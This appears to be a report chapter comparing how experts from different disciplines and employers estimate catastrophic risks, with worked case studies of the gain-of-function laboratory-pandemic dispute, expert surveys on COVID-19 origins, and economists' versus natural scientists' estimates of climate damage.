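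The difference between disciplines has at least two innocent explanations. One is intellectual background. Biologists learn what radiation does to living tissue, while engineers learn how a container keeps radiation in, so each may give most weight to the part of the problem they understand. Another is selection, since students who already worry about the environment may prefer biology to nuclear engineering.

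Employers mattered independently of discipline. Scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked as business consultants, in federal organisations or in private research laboratories. Federal and state scientists differed in the direction their employers' positions would predict, since the federal government was trying to build a nuclear waste repository and the states were the places where it might put one. A tendency for public service to make experts cautious would not explain this difference. It might explain why, among the American toxicologists, government employees had been at least as ready as academics to trust animal evidence of cancer.

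Political outlook is harder to separate from the other two. Life scientists also strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented to them. This moral preference about how society should treat individuals is close to what Kahan means by a worldview, and it varied with discipline. A biologist's high estimate of the danger might therefore come from her training, her values or both. She could also oppose a repository solely because people had not consented to the risk, even if she and an engineer agreed about the probability of a leak.

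These comparisons also don't show that the differences were large. Barke and Jenkins-Smith counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. With 1,011 people split into two equal groups, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation would pass this test. Such a gap would be real but trivial compared with the disagreement within each group.

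Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, give ideology a larger role. They propose that concern about new technologies among some elite groups is partly a surrogate for criticism of American society, and support this with studies of several such groups, including scientists and journalists. The argument applies equally to admirers of American business, who may understate the danger of a reactor just as critics may exaggerate it. A correlation between politics and perceived risk also does not show which came first, since an engineer who has seen a company conceal an accident may become more critical of business.

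People's worldview probably also affects which technologies they take an interest in. In the nanotechnology study, participants who already knew about the subject viewed it more favourably, but they were also less worried about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, which knowledge of nanotechnology is unlikely to explain. Kahan found that people who were both hierarchical and strongly individualistic were the most likely to say they knew about nanotechnology, and concluded that their outlook probably explained both the interest and the optimism. If specialists choose their subjects in the same way, the people who know most about a technology will tend to be unusually comfortable with it, even if they study it honestly.

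The anthropologist Steve Rayner suggested that worldviews belong to institutions more than to individuals. A person takes on one outlook at work and another at home, and argues accordingly in each place. If so, employer and worldview are hardly rival explanations, because working for a nuclear laboratory would itself give a scientist the laboratory's outlook. Kahan doubts Rayner's suggestion, but says it could be tested by moving people at random between settings such as power plants and universities and seeing whether their opinions on unrelated risks change too. Surveying people where they already work would not rule out the possibility that people with certain worldviews end up in certain jobs. Murrie and colleagues did not test whether a few hours' work for the prosecution also changed the forensic experts' views on an unrelated risk such as climate change.

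### Judges inside and outside their field

An experiment with judges gives the best reason to think that experts can set their own values aside. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues gave two legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, a group had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against leaving debris there. Some participants read that the group was helping immigrants, and others read that its members were construction workers. This difference did not affect what the law meant.

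What the group was doing mattered a great deal to the public. Among hierarchical individualists, 77 percent found a violation when the group was helping immigrants and 41 percent when it was building something. Egalitarian communitarians showed the opposite pattern, with 52 percent finding a violation when the group was helping immigrants and 74 percent when it was building. In the second problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, and the researchers varied whether the centre supported or opposed abortion.

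Across both problems, members of the public were on average 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that outcome suited their values. Lawyers were 2 points more likely to do so and judges 5 points less likely, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The students were 12 points more likely, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out either no effect or one as large as the public's.

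Kahan and colleagues also calculated that the judges' results were 20 times more probable if values had no effect than if they had an effect of 10 points, but only 2.7 times more probable than if they had an effect of 5 points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a large bias but only weak evidence against a small one.

The judges resisted the influence of their cultural worldview only in legal reasoning. When the researchers asked about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, judges and lawyers split along cultural lines, as the public did. Kahan and colleagues explain the difference with the political scientist Howard Margolis's theory that professional judgement consists largely of recognising patterns. A strong chess player sees which positions are promising because she has played thousands of games and learned from the results. In the same way, a judge has seen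 enough cases to notice what matters in a new one, and this leaves less room for her sympathies.

Risk experts may be similarly protected from the influence of worldview on some questions within their own field. But this protection depends on having seen many similar cases and found out which judgements were mistaken, and nobody has that experience of a global catastrophe. An engineer can learn from hundreds of corroded waste containers how quickly a new one will corrode, but she has no such cases to teach her whether anyone will dig up the waste in 5,000 years. Paul Slovic, who helped to run the toxicologist surveys, argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that worldviews and values influence scientists too, particularly "at the limits of their expertise". Estimating extinction risk usually takes even leading specialists well past those limits.

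The experiment also measured whether values divided the judges, not whether the judges were right. If legal training had given them all the same bias, they would have agreed with one another and the experiment would not have detected it. This matters less in law, where agreement among judges helps settle what a statute means. The probability of a reactor accident does not depend on what engineers believe, so a profession whose members share a worldview could agree on a wrong estimate.

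An expert who estimates a risk by multiplying factors often combines some that have a long record with others that have none. If Margolis's theory is right, experts with opposing values should mostly agree on the first kind and diverge on the second. Researchers could check this by measuring experts' worldviews and asking them to estimate each factor separately, since the final probability alone would not show which factors their values had influenced.

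## Virologists and epidemiologists on the risk of a laboratory pandemic

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new property, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn how a dangerous strain could arise in nature. The dispute about it began in 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam announced that his team had created an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

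H5N1 rarely passes between people in nature, but it has killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Some epidemiologists feared that a laboratory worker could catch an altered strain and start a pandemic. Fouchier and his critics both estimated this risk, and their results for a single laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million. Unlike most experts on catastrophes, they published every factor in their calculations, so readers can see which choices led to the difference.

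### Two estimates from one accident record

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, the epidemiologists Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) use past accidents to estimate the risk of a laboratory infection. American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, have about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years (100 laboratory-years) would have an 18 percent chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

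An infected worker does not always start an epidemic, because the first few cases may happen to infect nobody. If each case infects 1.5 others on average, and the number varies purely by chance, the virus spreads widely 58 percent of the time. If a few people do most of the infecting, it does so less often. Lipsitch and Galvani cite models that give a chance of 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying this by the 18 percent chance of at least one infection at the ten laboratories within the decade gives a roughly 1 to 11 percent chance that they start a pandemic in that time.

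Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take the infection rate from American reports for 2004 to 2010 on "select agents", microbes and toxins that the government regulates especially strictly. The reports list four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3. To estimate the death toll, they assume that a pandemic would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's population and kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. They give the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs multiply to between 17 million and 1.6 billion. The 2 million is probably a misprint for 20 million, which fits the paper's later totals.

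Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same reports a month later. Since none of the infections involved a virus, he put the rate below one in 70,000 a year for each person with access to select agents. He then lowered it to one in 10 million to account for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training, vaccinated staff and antiviral drugs. At that rate, the laboratory's ten workers would have one infection in a million years. He also lowered his estimate of the chance of onward spread, and concluded that an infection would escape less than once in 33 billion years. He called this risk negligible because the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

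The table compares the calculations for one laboratory in one year. The last column gives the factor by which each of Fouchier's choices lowers the result.

| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in the record | 4, from any microbe | Fewer than 1, viruses only | 4 |
| People with access | 34, the average in the record | 10 | 3.4 |
| Extra containment and training | No allowance | Cuts risk to a tenth | 10 |
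| Vaccinated staff | No further allowance | Prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | No further allowance | Prevent 80% of infections | 5 |
| **Chance of an infection** | **1 in 500** | **1 in 1 million** | **2,000** |
| Virus shed by a treated worker | No allowance | A hundredth | 100 |
| Quarantine | No allowance | Cuts spread to a hundredth | 100 |
| Weaker spread in people | No allowance | Half | 2 |
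| **Chance that it spreads** | **5 to 60%** | **0.00025 to 0.003%** | **20,000** |
| **Chance of a pandemic** | **1 in 10,000 to 1 in 800** | **1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion** | **40 million** |

Much of the gap comes from the factor of 10 for extra containment and the two factors of 100, all of them round numbers. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of 400.

### Which accidents count

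Fouchier had some reason to exclude bacteria. The reports list eleven infections across all levels of containment, and none was viral. Neither side knew how much of the work involved viruses. If viruses infected staff as readily as other microbes did, the chance of seeing no viral infections among the eleven would be about 1 percent if a third of the work was with viruses, and 31 percent if a tenth was.

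However, Fouchier estimated the risk badly from his count of zero infections. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby object that he left out bacterial infections but still counted the years laboratories spent working with bacteria. They also point out that the 95% upper limit after n trials without an event is 3/n, while Fouchier used 1/n. With his n of 2,044, the upper limit is 0.15 percent, only slightly below the 0.2 percent he was trying to correct.

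The choice of accident record matters even more. Lipsitch and Inglesby also looked at the level 3 laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. This is about 1 percent per full-time worker per year, roughly 170 times the rate per person in the select-agent reports. Part of the difference must be because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time in it, and part may be due to older safety practices. An analyst with no preferred answer could defend starting from either record.

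Fouchier does use sealed cabinets, and a national average does not account for them. But he admits that nobody had measured how much they help, and Lipsitch and Inglesby call his factor of ten arbitrary. They also accuse him of counting vaccines and drugs twice, since many of the workers in the American record already had both. They think the clinical evidence supports a five- to eightfold reduction in the virus a treated worker would shed, rather than a hundredfold one.

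Human error is a more serious problem because it can make several safeguards useless at once. In three incidents that became public in 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) removed dangerous material from high-containment laboratories. They believed that samples of anthrax and Ebola were no longer infectious, and did not know that another sample contained H5N1. Sealed cabinets in a high-containment laboratory do not protect workers who later handle the material in another laboratory, and those workers may also be unvaccinated.

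If such mistakes cause only 1 percent of the infections in the American record, the yearly chance of an infection would be at least 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times Fouchier's figure. Nobody would know whom to quarantine, so the chance of a pandemic would be about 400,000 times his estimate.

Even within one laboratory, drugs and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure. Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, cites a study that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5 to 15 percent. At 5 percent, quarantine cannot reduce the risk more than twentyfold, however strictly the laboratory enforces it. Fouchier thought undetected exposures unlikely because his laboratory monitors its equipment electronically. He may be right, but an estimate of once in 33 billion years can hold only if almost every exposure is detected. Lipsitch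 and Inglesby therefore apply Ord and colleagues' argument that a tiny calculated probability should be adjusted for the chance that the calculation is wrong.

Both sides also used the ferret evidence selectively. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and kill far fewer of them than the critics assumed. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the research had been justified by the claim that ferrets show what could happen in people. If one in four such viruses were dangerous to humans, they said, the risk would be a quarter as large, but officials who used the results to spot dangerous strains in nature would be pursuing a harmless one three times out of four. The critics assume that what spreads among ferrets would spread among people when they estimate risk, but stress that a mutation's effect doesn't carry over reliably from one strain to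 another when they estimate benefits. It can be defended as caution to assume the worst about a hazard while demanding proof of a benefit, but this is a view about how to act under uncertainty and has little to do with virology.

### One laboratory or thirty

Fouchier estimated the risk from his own laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, considered the combined risk from all laboratories doing such work. If each of n laboratories has a yearly chance p of an infection that reaches the community, the chance of at least one such infection in y years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿʸ.

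| Yearly chance per laboratory | One laboratory, ten years | Thirty laboratories, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (American record) | 2% | 45% |
| 1 in 5,000 (Klotz's guess for a stricter laboratory) | 0.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 in 1 million (Fouchier) | 0.001% | 0.03% |

Klotz argues that even the last figure, 0.03 percent, is too high to accept. He multiplies it by a 10 percent chance that an infection becomes a pandemic and by 140 million deaths, which gives an average of 4,200 deaths over the decade, or 14 per laboratory per year. He says no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

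Most of this result comes from Klotz's higher figure for onward spread. He accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument but replaced Fouchier's figure for onward spread, at most 3 in 100,000, with 10 percent. With Fouchier's figure, the thirty laboratories would be expected to cause about one death in ten years.

In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, Fouchier complained that Klotz had not justified this change. He also said that "just over a handful" of laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safeguards. With six laboratories instead of thirty, Klotz's 45 percent would fall to 11 percent. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* repeats Klotz's later count of 14 laboratories as of 2017, which would give 24 percent. The number of laboratories matters for policy, but it explains very little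 of the disagreement, because the estimates for a single laboratory already differed by a factor of 40 million.

Fouchier conceded three points that Lipsitch and Inglesby had raised. The tenfold benefit of his safeguards was an assumption that needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately stealing and releasing a virus. He gave no revised estimate. Removing the tenfold benefit and the protection from vaccination would raise his figure for infections about thirtyfold, but his estimate of the chance of a pandemic would still be less than a millionth of his critics' estimate.

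### Interests and training

Fouchier had an obvious incentive to find the risk small. He was judging his own laboratory, and he disclosed that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded his research and that he held a patent on a related technique. All eight of his choices lower the estimate. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because an honest person listing safeguards that others had left out would also make only reductions. It is more revealing that he acknowledges that the record's denominator is too large, so the true rate is higher, but doesn't adjust for it. Lipsitch and Inglesby list five reasons why their figures might be too high and three why they might be too low, although they don't adjust for these either.

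Fouchier had also seen how his own staff worked, while his critics had to rely on a national average for all laboratories, good and bad. A car insurer's average is similarly a poor guide to one unusually careful driver, but most drivers would say they are unusually careful.

The critics had incentives too. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted to replace the experiments with safer work, such as computer modelling, studies of single proteins and universal flu vaccines, and epidemiology could gain from this change. They also called for an impartial assessment and predicted in the same article that it would show the risks to be "unjustifiable", which gave them a reason to hope that it did. Klotz worked for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which aims to reduce the danger from weapons. These incentives were probably weaker than Fouchier's, since none of the critics would have lost their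 main line of research if the estimated risk had been low.

Intellectual background can explain the form of the two arguments. Epidemiologists study rates in populations, and many have learned to distrust explanations of why one group is an exception. Virologists work with particular strains, doses and barriers, so they treat a sealed cabinet as strong evidence of safety even when nobody has measured its effect on accident rates. Rozell concludes that the sides disagreed about what counts as evidence. Fouchier considered the CDC's mistakes irrelevant because they had infected nobody and had happened in a different kind of laboratory, while the critics thought they showed how safety procedures fail. At a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier told Lipsitch, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense," though he published his own numbers the next month.

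With so few people involved, it is difficult to separate the effect of training from that of incentives. Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, is a useful comparison because he is a virologist with no influenza experiments to protect. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, he argued that governments and funders urgently had to address the dangers of this research. One person is little evidence, but his position is easier to explain by what experts stood to lose than by their discipline.

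For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology, for 30 to 80 minutes each. They describe an "engineering mindset", in which curiosity about how things work leaves little interest in how to govern them. One senior AI researcher called policy questions boring and distressing. If this attitude is common, some scientists may underestimate a danger without any motivated reasoning, simply because they have never thought much about it.

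Interviewees mostly explained other people's behaviour by money and careers, though they had few complaints about academic incentives. A microbiologist argued that researchers follow the rules to avoid losing their funding. Interviewees also tended to see dangers more readily in a neighbouring field than in their own. Outsiders sometimes notice risks that insiders have grown used to, so this tendency is not enough reason to dismiss the epidemiologists' criticism of virology.

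The study can only suggest explanations. Nathan and Hyams recruited interviewees through their own contacts and then through those people's recommendations. Four fifths of the interviewees worked in the United States, and only about seven were in biotechnology. Many described themselves as unusually interested in policy. They may have misjudged their colleagues, or people with no interest in policy may have declined to be interviewed. The study did not compare interviewees' probability estimates, so it can't show whether an engineering mindset lowers them.

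### An outside assessment

According to Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2016), the White House paused funding in October 2014 for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and called for a review of the experiments' risks and benefits. The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, to do the analysis.

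In *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016), Klotz used Gryphon's numbers to calculate the risk from bird flu research. He put the chance that an infected worker at one of ten laboratories would start a pandemic within ten years at 1.8 in 100,000. Lipsitch and Galvani's figures for the same programme are 500 to 6,000 times higher than Klotz's. If all ten laboratories had the risk that Fouchier claimed for his own, the chance would be 6,000 to 72,000 times lower than Klotz's estimate.

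An assessor with no laboratory or campaign to defend supplied numbers that led to an answer far from both sides' estimates. We would expect this if each side had leaned toward its own interests, but also if they had simply made different honest guesses. The calculation is limited because a critic of the research made it and it covers only accidental infections of staff.

The assessment did not end the dispute. Klotz (2019) wrote in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* that the government's process had left no time for carefully developed arguments and that new data required a new calculation. Rozell had predicted in 2015 that a single assessment would not produce agreement, because the data were sparse and the parties disagreed about values. For example, scientists could not predict a virus's behaviour from its genes. Critics thought this made the experiments useless for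 public health, while supporters thought it was the reason to do them.

Experts agreed more about safer methods. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the other ferret study that began the controversy, accepted at the 2014 symposium that researchers could do some of the work with less dangerous viruses or by removing functions from a virus. A laboratory can adopt such methods without deciding whether its risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

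### The origin of COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic prompted specialists to consider whether a research accident had already caused a global catastrophe. The answer matters for claims about laboratories in general, though it would be weak evidence about a flu laboratory in Rotterdam. The question also makes it possible to compare the views of larger numbers of virologists and epidemiologists.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Medical Brief reports that 168 of the 1,138 people invited gave usable answers, and that 46 percent of the 168 were virologists and 44 percent epidemiologists. Respondents on average put the probability of a natural origin at 77 percent and of a research accident at 21 percent, according to Enserink (2024), in *Virologists and epidemiologists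 back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests*. About a fifth thought an accident was more likely than not.

Ackerman and colleagues found similar beliefs among experts with different backgrounds. This is evidence against the idea that virologists and epidemiologists generally see laboratory risk differently, and it suggests that the flu dispute had more to do with the particular people involved. However, virologists reportedly gave a lower chance that a laboratory accident would cause a future pandemic. Self-interest or better knowledge of laboratories could explain this, but the survey data don't show which.

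The response rate was only 15 percent, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Many respondents also knew less than one might expect. Enserink reports that 78 percent were unfamiliar with DEFUSE, a rejected 2018 grant proposal for work on bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and that a third claimed to know a paper the surveyors had made up.

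Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within months or a few years, came to nearly the same answer as the experts. For Good Judgment's *Superforecasting COVID Origins* (2024), they debated the evidence in more than 750 comments. *Superforecasting the origins of the Covid-19 pandemic* reports that they gave a natural origin an average probability of about 75 percent. They had no professional stake in laboratory research, so the agreement suggests that self-interest did not greatly distort the experts' average. This evidence is weaker because the forecasters had to rely largely on what specialists had written.

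These averages are hard to reconcile with great confidence that laboratories never start pandemics. Fouchier had argued that because natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, the next one was orders of magnitude more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Someone who thought before COVID-19 that only one pandemic in 1,000 would begin with a research accident could reach the experts' 21 percent only with evidence about 270 times more probable under an accident than under a natural origin. The experts must either have found such evidence or started with a much higher prior.

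Experts still disagree about what the evidence shows, even when they look at the same city. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright (2024) told the US Senate that Wuhan was the world's centre of high-risk research on SARS-related bat viruses, and that this strongly supports a research origin. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025), in *COVID conspiracies hamper our ability to prevent next pandemic*, say that the outbreak began in exactly the type of setting where animal viruses are known to reach people, and that the laboratory explanation "defies logic". Ebright's reference class is cities with coronavirus laboratories, and theirs is places with a trade in live wild animals. Wuhan belongs to both, so its location alone cannot settle which explanation is right without an estimate of how often outbreaks start in each kind of place.

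Virology also has more at stake than it did in 2011. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), a review in the *Journal of Virology*, argues that the theory has fed an anti-science movement that endangers researchers and pandemic preparedness. Those harms may be real, but they also give virologists a reason to hope the theory is false.

### American policy since the first pause

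Influenza researchers imposed the first pause themselves. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that the two ferret studies' lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reports Wain-Hobson's objection that the researchers had initiated the restart, which did not reflect the opinions of governments, funders and international organisations.

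The government's 2014 pause affected few projects. Lipsitch and Inglesby mention 18 at the NIH that possibly met its definition. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes how the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. The framework covers viruses that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent, if those viruses are likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. It excludes strains found in nature, however dangerous.

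Officials then had to judge the risks and benefits of each project, and the critics began to focus on how officials made those judgments. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) asked the government to publish its reviews before the work began and to have senior officials approve each experiment. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect a year later.

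President Trump replaced that plan on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. His executive order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran and in others where the government considers oversight inadequate. It also paused such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 rules. The order contains no estimate of how likely an accident is. Officials who apply it must decide which experiments are dangerous, and much of the expertise they need comes from scientists whose funding depends on those decisions.

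## Economists and natural scientists on the damage from climate change

Global warming has already begun, and nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing it, as do the economists who model its effects. These experts disagree about how much harm a given amount of warming will do and how much it is worth paying to avoid it. Their disputes are therefore more about severity and acceptability than likelihood, whereas Fouchier and his critics argued about whether a catastrophe would begin at all.

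### Nordhaus's nineteen experts

In the early 1990s William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, interviewed ten economists, four other social scientists and five natural scientists and engineers about the damage from climate change. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus 1994) describes the range of their estimates as enormous, with an especially large difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists.

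Each expert estimated how far warming would reduce world output in three scenarios: 3°C by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. The estimates were to include harms without a market price, such as the loss of species. Each expert gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being too high, and a high figure that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being too low.

One climate scientist refused to answer. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, quote his amazement that economists could turn a single global temperature into a forecast of economic harm. The best guesses of the other 18 ranged from 0 to 21 percent of world output for 3°C, and from 0.8 to 62 percent for 6°C by 2090. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, published the individual answers and these averages:

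| Group | Loss at 3°C by 2090 (%) | Loss at 6°C by 2090 (%) | High figure, 6°C by 2090 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0 | 38.5 | 65.0 |
| Environmental economists | 6.6 | 13.3 | 31.8 |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| All 18 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 21.7 |

The natural scientists expected about nine times as much damage as the mainstream group at 3°C of warming, and about ten times as much at 6°C. Keen and colleagues put the ratio at 30, but the sentence they quote from Nordhaus seems to describe the potential for a calamity rather than the expected damage.

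Even the ratio of nine depends on very few people. The natural scientists' averages exactly match those of two respondents, who expected losses of 21 and 5 percent at 3°C. Without the higher answer, the ratio would be about three. A single high answer also raised the environmental economists' average. It could only reach 6.6 percent if the group included the respondent who answered 16.3 percent, so the other two members must have averaged less than 2 percent. One of the three most pessimistic experts was therefore an economist, although Keen and colleagues had deduced that all three were climate scientists.

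The way Nordhaus combined the answers also affected the result. For a later analysis he used a trimmed mean, which ignores the three highest and three lowest answers. This is a standard way to limit the effect of a few wild guesses, and it lowers the average loss at 3°C from 3.6 to 1.8 percent. But Roughgarden and Schneider point out that it also removed every natural scientist who had answered, because they were all among the most pessimistic respondents.

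### Adaptation or thresholds

Economists express the harm as a damage function, a formula that converts a rise in temperature into a loss of output. To build his first one, Nordhaus sorted American output by its sensitivity to climate. In 1991 he judged that 3 percent came from highly sensitive activities such as farming, 10 percent from moderately sensitive ones, and 87 percent from activities that climate change would hardly affect. From the parts he could measure, he estimated that 3°C of warming would cost the United States a quarter of one percent of its income. He raised this to 1 percent to allow for what he had left out, and called the adjustment "purely ad hoc".

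For his model of the world economy, called DICE, he added another third because poorer countries depend more on agriculture. He also assumed that damage rises with the square of the temperature increase ΔT, which gave

D = 0.0133 × (ΔT/3)².

Keen and colleagues criticise the version D = 0.00227 × ΔT², which gives a loss of about 2 percent at 3°C and 8 percent at 6°C.

These numbers seem less strange to someone trained to expect substitution and adaptation. When something becomes scarce, its price rises and people switch to something else. Farmers can change crops, and cities can build sea walls. *Economists and Ecologists* (Patt, 1997) mentions a bet in which the economist Julian Simon correctly predicted that the prices of several natural resources would fall, while the ecologist Paul Ehrlich expected scarcity to raise them. Economists also compare the damage with growth. If output grows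 by 2 percent a year, it will be about seven times as large in a century, and losing 8 percent of it would cancel about four years of growth.

Natural scientists pay more attention to thresholds, beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Warming might, for example, make the melting of the Greenland ice sheet unavoidable. Nordhaus's formula has no thresholds. The loss at 6°C is always four times the loss at 3°C, even if the ice sheet passes a threshold between those temperatures. The natural scientists in his survey worried about such changes, while the economists stressed people's ability to cope. According to Patt, the natural scientists thought of tropical diseases spreading and the economists thought of farming in Siberia.

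The experts also differed over what counts as damage. One economist told Nordhaus that he did not care about ants, except as a source of drugs. Roughgarden and Schneider found that experts who predicted larger losses tended to attribute a larger share of them to things that national accounts leave out. So two experts could expect the same number of extinctions and still report very different damage.

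Cultural theorists attribute the disagreement to economists being individualists and ecologists being egalitarians. Patt reports this view but warns that such groupings can be circular, since we may call an analysis "economic" because of the same assumptions we want to explain. He also cites a comparison of many economic models in which eight assumptions accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in projected costs. The comparison doesn't show whether training, values or evidence led the modellers to choose those assumptions.

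### What later surveys found

Economists who study climate change now expect much more damage than the mainstream group did in 1994. Howard and Sylvan (2015), in *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change*, surveyed 365 economists who had published on the subject in leading journals. On average, they expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost about 10 percent of world output, and they put the chance of a catastrophic loss of 25 percent or more at over 20 percent. Nordhaus's experts had put this chance at 4.8 percent on average, and half of them had put it at 0.5 percent or less.

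For *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (2021), Howard and Sylvan surveyed 738 economists out of 2,169 invited. The median estimate was that 3°C of warming by 2075 would reduce output by 5 percent, and the mean was 8.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in the DICE model. Three quarters of the economists thought immediate and drastic action was necessary, up from half in 2015.

Part of the rise could come from who was surveyed rather than from economists changing their minds. Eight of Nordhaus's ten economists worked mainly outside environmental economics, whereas Howard and Sylvan invited only people who had published on climate change, and someone who thinks warming is trivial has less reason to write about it. Only 212 to 342 people answered the forecasting questions in 2021, at most 16 percent of those invited, although the researchers found no sign that late respondents answered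 differently.

Some respondents also gave implausible forecasts for the near future. In February 2021, the survey asked them about the damage from 1.2°C of warming in 2025. Howard and Sylvan discarded the most extreme answers with the method they had used in 2015, but the remaining estimates still ran as high as 45 percent of world output. They then trimmed more heavily, which lowered the maximum to 18 percent, a loss they compared to the Great Depression. The median was a believable 1 percent, so the typical answer is more reliable than the average. But if some specialists were this far off about a date four years away, their figures for 2075 deserve little trust.

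Few surveys have compared economists with natural scientists since 1994. Pindyck (2016), in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, asked both groups how likely climate change was to reduce output by various amounts within 50 years, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent the worst losses. He used their answers to calculate each group's average social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide. It was about $170 for economists and at least $300 for climate scientists.

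That is a ratio of about 1.8, compared with nine in Nordhaus's survey. The two ratios measure different things, because the cost per ton also depends on how many tons must be avoided. Still, the disciplines look much closer in Pindyck's survey, which, unlike Nordhaus's, does not depend on two scientists. Individual answers varied widely. When Pindyck removed outliers and kept only the respondents who were most confident in their answers, the cost fell to between $80 and $100 per ton, still at least twice the $40 or so that the US government had calculated from models like DICE.

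Frances Moore and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 published estimates of the social cost of carbon and surveyed the researchers who had produced them. The researchers thought the published estimates were too low, partly because models left out some kinds of damage. Adjusting the estimates to reflect their views raised the average from $132 to $283 a ton. Most of those surveyed specialized in climate economics, so the dispute is no longer simply between worried scientists and relaxed economists.

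### Keen's attack on the damage functions

The economist Steve Keen argues in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020) that the damage could be at least ten times worse than economists have forecast, and might threaten civilisation.

Keen and colleagues first criticize the assumption that climate change will hardly affect 87 percent of the economy. Because most of those activities take place indoors or underground, they believe Nordhaus confused climate with weather. A factory sheltered from the weather still needs workers, electricity and materials. They cite an estimate that with 5.5°C of warming, New York would have 55 days a year hot and humid enough to kill a healthy person within hours. By Nordhaus's formula, the same warming would reduce world output by about 7 percent.

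Another common method compares hot places with cold ones. Alaska and Maryland have similar incomes despite very different temperatures, which might suggest that temperature hardly matters. Keen and colleagues reply that this ignores trade, since states as different as Alaska and Florida would both produce far less without grain from Iowa. If Iowa becomes too hot for grain, farmers cannot simply move north, because the soil there is poorer. Comparing states today also leaves out conditions that none of them has experienced.

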